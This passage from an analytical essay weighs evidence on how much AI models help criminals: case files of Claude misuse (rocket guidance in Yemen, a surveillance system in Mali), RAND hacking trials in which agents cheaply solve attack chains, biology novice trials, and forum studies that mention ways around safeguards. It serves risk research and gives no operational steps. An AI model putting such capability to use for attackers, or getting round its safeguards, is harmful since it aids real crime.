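Details from the case can narrow the range when analysts combine them with group data. *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators* (2019) covers harms that occur through a chain of observed steps. If each step affects only the next and there is no confounding, the probability for the whole chain is the product of the probabilities for its links. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the attackers needed AI to build a tool, an 80 per cent chance that they needed the tool to break in, and certainty that they had to break in to steal the data. The probability that AI was necessary for the theft is then 40 per cent. If the file shows that they also had a working password, the 80 per cent figure should be much lower. The probability for each link still has to come from data on comparable attackers.

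The analysis so far treats harm as something that either happens or doesn't, but AI may also affect how much harm is done. For example, thieves might have taken half as much without it. *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* (2024) extends the method to ordered outcomes, such as small, medium and large losses.

### Mechanisms and rare events

Reading a case closely can show which obstacle AI removed. In one operation that Anthropic describes, someone who knew no Arabic used Claude to run a covert recruitment effort in an Arabic dialect over several days. The investigator only has to judge whether this person would have found an interpreter or another translation tool without AI. Researchers can also use cases like this to choose which skills to test in an experiment and which comparators to include.

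Some harms continue after the person misusing the model stops using it. A consultant in Mali used Claude to design a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards for the country's intelligence service. The system runs on local models, so banning the consultant did not shut it down. A study that ended at the ban would miss the system's later effects.

Case files are most valuable for severe events that are too rare to average over. Anthropic's report describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and went back to Claude within hours to find out why. A dataset of completed attacks would include no harm from this group. But a government would reasonably care more about it than about thousands of phishing attempts, so even a rough judgement of how much Claude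 helped would be useful. The file also contains evidence about the group's alternatives to Claude. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the group had built simulation tools that worked without Claude.

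## Evidence from trials and from crime data

Investigators working from case files have to judge what Y(0), the outcome without AI, would have been. Researchers who run a trial can observe it in the participants they assign to work without AI, but those participants are volunteers rather than criminals. Crime data cover real misusers, including many whom no provider has banned, but nobody assigned their access to AI.

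### A trial of hacking

The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned RAND, a nonprofit research institute, to test how much AI helps non-expert attackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants attempted challenges in network operations, operating-system exploitation, and finding and exploiting software flaws. Only half could use AI. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

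The challenges formed three complete attack chains of varying difficulty:

| Outcome | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the easiest chain | 18 percentage points higher with AI | 5 points higher with AI |
| Completing the harder chains | Almost nobody, with or without AI | Almost nobody, with or without AI |
| Speed of those who completed a challenge | 2.2 times faster with AI | 1.4 times faster with AI |

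Most of the estimated effects on completion were not statistically significant, and neither was the difference in speed. If the participants were spread evenly over two skill levels and two arms, each group would have about 39 people. With success rates near 50 per cent, the 95 per cent interval would run from about −4 to 40 points for the novices' 18-point gain, and from about −18 to 44 points for the 13-point difference between the gains of novices and technical participants. The trial is therefore weak evidence that novices gain more.

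Another problem is that the speed comparison includes only people who finished. If AI allowed some weaker novices to finish, they probably took longer than the others, so the true gain in speed could be larger than 2.2 times.

AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues think it gave them basic skills, motivation to continue, or both. If motivation matters, AI may increase the number of attempts as well as the success rate. Safeguards held people back. Half of those with AI encountered refusals, and 40 per cent of that half needed three or more follow-up messages.

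The results went out of date within months. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), the RAND team gave the same challenges to Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each one in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The prompts required no real knowledge of hacking, and a person stepped in only when a process hung. Participants in the earlier trial had eight hours and access to the chatbots available in August 2025.

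The second study tested a model rather than people, but the first study's control group provides a baseline. Almost nobody without AI completed the harder chains, so AI may raise the completion rate on those tasks by close to 100 percentage points for someone who can install Claude Code. The gain would be smaller against a real company, since nobody was defending the test systems. One model also used progress that another had left on a target, so the runs were not all independent.

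### Trials in biology

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran a much longer trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks modelled on the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and 77, chosen at random, could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know who had used AI.

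Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The risk ratio was 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut success by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4 per cent with AI and 18.8 per cent without it. At the control group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

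AI seemed to help more with individual steps. In the cell culture task, 68.8 per cent of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others (p = 0.059). The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers monitored. Using a statistical model that combined all the tasks, the researchers estimated a 1.42-fold gain on a typical task (interval 0.74 to 2.62), but they chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished. Even so, this trial is far better evidence than earlier laboratory studies. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), from Los Alamos National Laboratory, was a pilot with at most ten participants.

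AI helps novices much more with biology done on a computer than with laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). A provider's logs record questions and answers of this kind but not what happens in the laboratory, so an analyst who judged uplift from the logs alone could overstate it.

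The usual explanation for the gap is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire only by doing laboratory work. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues think that wrong advice from the models was also a cause. Their November 2026 paper, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, is a reanalysis of Hong and colleagues' trial. In one task, participants first had to choose pieces of DNA, which they could do on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, of whom 12 completed the task. But the laboratory notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt.

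The success rate at the practical stage could therefore be 12 out of 29, or 41 per cent, rather than 21 per cent. This is probably too high for the whole group, because people who got the first step right may also have been better in the laboratory. Still, the reanalysis gives a reason to expect more uplift from newer models, because Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes.

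### What volunteers cannot show

A trial has a complete list of participants, so failures count as much as successes, and assessors measure the outcome in the same way whether or not someone used AI. A file of banned accounts has neither advantage. But because every volunteer in a trial has agreed to attempt the task, trials provide little evidence about how many people AI would draw into crime, or how often existing criminals would attempt it.

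Volunteers also have different incentives from malicious users. Hong and colleagues paid people by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study, and no participant risked prison. A committed malicious user might work harder than a volunteer, or might abandon a plan that a volunteer would keep trying.

The short time for practice probably lowers the uplift that trials measure. A misuser can spend months learning what a model is good at and building tools around it. Participants in the biology trial could not practise at home, and 40 per cent of those with AI never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped the model to find the problem. Other rules raise the estimate, because participants could not hire anyone, ask a friend or post a question online, and real misusers can do all of these without AI. A post by one of the trial's senior authors (METR,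 2026) concludes that nobody yet knows whether such trials over- or underestimate real effects.

Trials are also slow. According to METR, this one cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and companies launched four new frontier models while it was running. Participants got access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 partway through, so the AI available to them in August was different from what they had in June.

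### AI in the control group

A trial underestimates uplift if people in the control group secretly use AI, just as stolen access shrinks the effect of assignment. Suppose AI raises success by 15 points for anyone who uses it, and everyone in the AI group uses it. If 30 per cent of the control group also use it, the observed difference between the groups is only 10.5 points.

Hong and colleagues blocked AI websites and AI summaries in search results. In an exit survey, 4 of the 76 people in the control group admitted to using AI, each in no more than a quarter of sessions. Even if all four had used it constantly, the estimate would shrink by only about 5 per cent, and excluding them changed none of the conclusions. The true number may be higher, since the survey asked people to admit breaking a rule. Keeping a control group free of AI will get harder as companies build it into search engines,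 phones and office software.

AI use in the control group is an error only if the comparator is a world without AI. A misuser who loses access to Claude can turn to an open-weight model, and a control group with the same open-weight model would represent that situation better. Trials and deployment records can complement each other here:

uplift over no AI = uplift over the alternative + what the alternative adds over no AI

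Suppose a provider withdraws a model, and a good natural experiment shows that misusers' success rate falls by 4 percentage points as they switch to an open-weight model. If a trial shows that the open-weight model raises the success rate by 9 points over web search, the withdrawn model's uplift over web search is 13 points. Adding the two figures is valid only if both studies measure the same outcome for similar people, and if misusers switch to the same model that the trial tested.

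### Applying a trial to real misusers

Misusers on a provider's service may have a different mix of skills from the volunteers in a trial. An analyst can adjust for this by estimating the effect separately for each skill group and weighting it by that group's share of misusers:

effect on misusers = Σ w_g × (success with AI in group g − success without AI in group g)

where w_g is the share of misusers in group g. Suppose 30 per cent of misusers are novices and 70 per cent are technical. With RAND's estimates for the easiest attack chain, the effect is 0.3 × 18 + 0.7 × 5 = 8.9 points. An even mix would give 11.5.

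This calculation rests on several assumptions:

- A misuser gains as much from AI as a volunteer in the same skill group, despite differences in motive, practice and resources.
- The trial includes every group that matters.
- Skill means the same thing in the trial and in the provider's records.
- Misusers have the same model, safeguards and alternatives as the volunteers had.
- Success at the trial's task represents success at the crime.

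The second assumption fails for RAND's trial if some misusers are experts. If 20 per cent of misusers are novices, 50 per cent are technical and 30 per cent are experts, the first two groups contribute 6.1 points to the overall effect. If the effect on experts could be anything from 0 to 20 points, the overall effect lies between 6.1 and 12.1 points.

Reweighting does not make a trial's estimate more precise. Under the rough assumptions used earlier, the interval around 8.9 points would run from about −8 to 26. Reweighting also changes the estimate only if the effect varies with the characteristic used for weighting. Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that the effect on cell culture depended on reasoning ability, earlier biology experience or earlier use of AI, but with 153 people they could easily have missed a moderate difference.

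Deployment records can supply the weights, but they show only the mix of detected misusers. Suppose half of all misusers are novices, so the true effect is 11.5 points. If the provider detects 40 per cent of novices and 10 per cent of technical misusers, novices make up 80 per cent of the detected group and the estimate is 15.4 points. If investigators concentrate on sophisticated attacks and these rates are reversed, the estimate is 7.6 points. Auditing unflagged accounts would help correct the weights, as would grading skill only from requests made before the model came out.

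The weights also depend on whether the question is about the average person or the average attempt. Counting each misuser once gives the effect on an average person's chance of success. To get the effect on an average attempt, each misuser should be weighted by the number of attempts they make. If the two groups are equally large and each technical misuser makes ten attempts for every one by a novice, weighting by attempts lowers the effect from 11.5 points to about 6.2.

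### What criminals write about AI

Trials can show that AI makes a crime easier without showing that anyone commits more of it. Official complaints are one possible source of that evidence. Sundriyal and colleagues cite FBI figures of more than 22,000 complaints about fraud involving AI in 2025, with losses above $893 million. But these figures include frauds that would have happened without AI and leave out those in which the victim never noticed the AI. Trends in total crime, such as the jump in reports that Luu and Samuel found after ChatGPT's release, are also imperfect evidence.

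Forum posts show how criminals say they use AI. In a Cambridge-led study, Hughes and colleagues searched CrimeBB, an archive of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. They used keywords to find 97,895 threads from the ChatGPT era, then sorted them into 122 topics with a topic model, software that groups texts with similar meanings. Eleven topics were about AI, and none of the eleven exceeded 100 threads in any month.

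The topic model probably misses new uses of AI, because it needs at least ten similar threads to form a topic. When the researchers checked it on boards devoted to AI, 43.7 per cent of the threads fitted no topic.

They therefore also read 3,203 threads. They drew 600 from random samples, half of them spread across the topics, and a language model picked the other 2,603 as relevant to AI-assisted coding. One researcher read more than 20,000 further discussions. The language model was right about relevance roughly 80 per cent of the time, but its finer labels were nearly always wrong. It marked 106 threads as describing how AI helped someone overcome a barrier, and an analyst who trusted those labels would have reported evidence of uplift that the threads did not contain.

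Hughes and colleagues found that most successful use of AI was in schemes that were already heavily automated, such as websites built to attract search traffic, social media bots and some romance scams. These schemes earn little per victim or page, so they benefit from producing more text cheaply. Chatbots sold specifically to criminals attracted a lot of excitement, but hardly anyone described using them successfully. Beginners who used AI to code struggled to spot and correct its mistakes. In the first half of 2026, people often complained that they had finished a project but could not make money from it.

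Hughes and colleagues argue that if AI were giving beginners a large advantage, the forums would have more guides, tools and services for sale. The argument is reasonable for criminal chatbots but weaker for coding agents, which anyone can buy directly from the developer. They saw forum members who asked for automated bots being told to use the mainstream products.

Sundriyal and colleagues' study of the darknet forum Dread covers fraud more narrowly. They searched 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from between February 2018 and January 2026 for 32 AI-related terms. The terms appeared in 1,102 posts and comments, or 0.3 per cent of the total. Mentions rose from 1.4 per month before ChatGPT's release to about 29 per month afterwards.

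| Stage of fraud | Posts and comments mentioning AI | Share of all posts and comments |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 682 | 1.04% |
| Stolen cards and data | 96 | 0.09% |
| Fraud techniques | 286 | 0.17% |
| Forged documents | 30 | 0.18% |
| Banks | 3 | 0.05% |
| Laundering | 5 | 0.04% |

The shares support a more modest conclusion than Sundriyal and colleagues' claim that AI has saturated the first three stages and barely touched the rest. Hacking stands out, but AI came up equally often in discussions of forged documents and fraud techniques, and half as often in those about stolen cards. The size of the bank and laundering communities only partly explains their low counts, since at the rate for fraud techniques they would have had about 11 and 19 mentions. AI also reached them late, 18 and 27 months after ChatGPT's release. However, a mention may be a joke, a news story or a complaint, and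 someone who uses AI every day may never write about it.

### Does AI help unskilled criminals?

Providers paint a different picture. Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts concluded that technical skill is a weak predictor of how much uplift a misuser gets, and its September 2026 report describes a single activist running a campaign that would recently have required many skilled operators. The forum researchers found that AI mostly helps people who already have skills. The sources differ in whom they cover, when, and what they measure:

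| Evidence | People | Period | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre and colleagues' trial | Volunteers below expert level | September 2025 to January 2026 | Completing set challenges |
| Hughes and colleagues' forums | People who post on open forums | November 2022 to July 2026 | What they write about AI |
| Sundriyal and colleagues' forum | Members of nine fraud communities | February 2018 to January 2026 | Mentions of AI |
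| Anthropic's banned accounts | Misusers whom Anthropic detected | March 2025 to March 2026 | Requests and risk scores |

Much of the disagreement could come from how cases are selected. Suppose AI lets 1 in 200 unskilled criminals do advanced work. Out of 100,000, 500 would succeed, more than enough to fill a provider's reports with striking cases. If the 600 randomly chosen threads came from 600 different unskilled criminals, only about three of them would have succeeded. If nine in ten of those who succeeded kept quiet about it, the researchers would most likely find none. Unskilled people would have done advanced work, as the provider reported, but it would be unusual, as the forum researchers concluded.

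Timing explains some of the remaining difference, because most of the forum posts are older than the agents that solved RAND's challenges. But in the spring and summer of 2026, beginners on the forums were still complaining even though publicly available agents could already complete attacks that RAND's volunteers had failed to complete.

The most likely explanation is that solving a technical challenge is different from profiting from crime. Hughes and colleagues argue that technical skill was never the main obstacle in ordinary cybercrime, because criminals could already buy or copy what they needed. They still have to find victims, avoid detection and collect the money. Safeguards may also matter. Forum members complained that ways around them were hard to find and usually stopped working within days, and the researchers credit safeguards with slowing down beginners.

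There is good evidence that, as of mid-2026, AI enables unskilled people to do advanced hacking, at least against undefended systems, but there isn't good evidence that large numbers of them are doing it and causing more harm as a result.

### Patterns that would settle the question

Each kind of evidence would look different if uplift were large, small or concentrated among a few people or crimes:

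| Uplift | Trials | Forums | Provider and crime records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large and widespread | Most skill groups gain a lot over the best alternative | Beginners report repeated success, and sellers of ready-made tools lose customers | People who were unskilled before they got the model cause traceable losses, and crime rises most where AI helps most |
| Small | Little gain over the alternatives, even after months of practice | Plenty of talk but few results | Heavy use of AI, with losses close to those of similar misusers without it |
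| Concentrated | Large gains for some skill groups or tasks and little for others | Success stories come from a few kinds of crime | A few people or types of crime account for most of the extra losses |

The evidence up to early 2026 best fits concentrated uplift, with gains mainly in mass-produced fraud and among people who could already program. RAND's second study is a good reason to expect larger effects on hacking by novices from now on. A new trial could test this by having novices attack actively defended systems with a current agent, an open-weight agent or no AI. Aguirre and colleagues also recommend a shared database that links AI misuse to malicious activity, which would help show whether any gain in the trial carries over to real attacks.

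If all three sources pointed to small uplift, that would be less reassuring about skilled, secretive misusers, who could still be gaining a great deal. RAND's trial excluded experts, open forums attract people who like to talk, and providers see only the misusers they catch.
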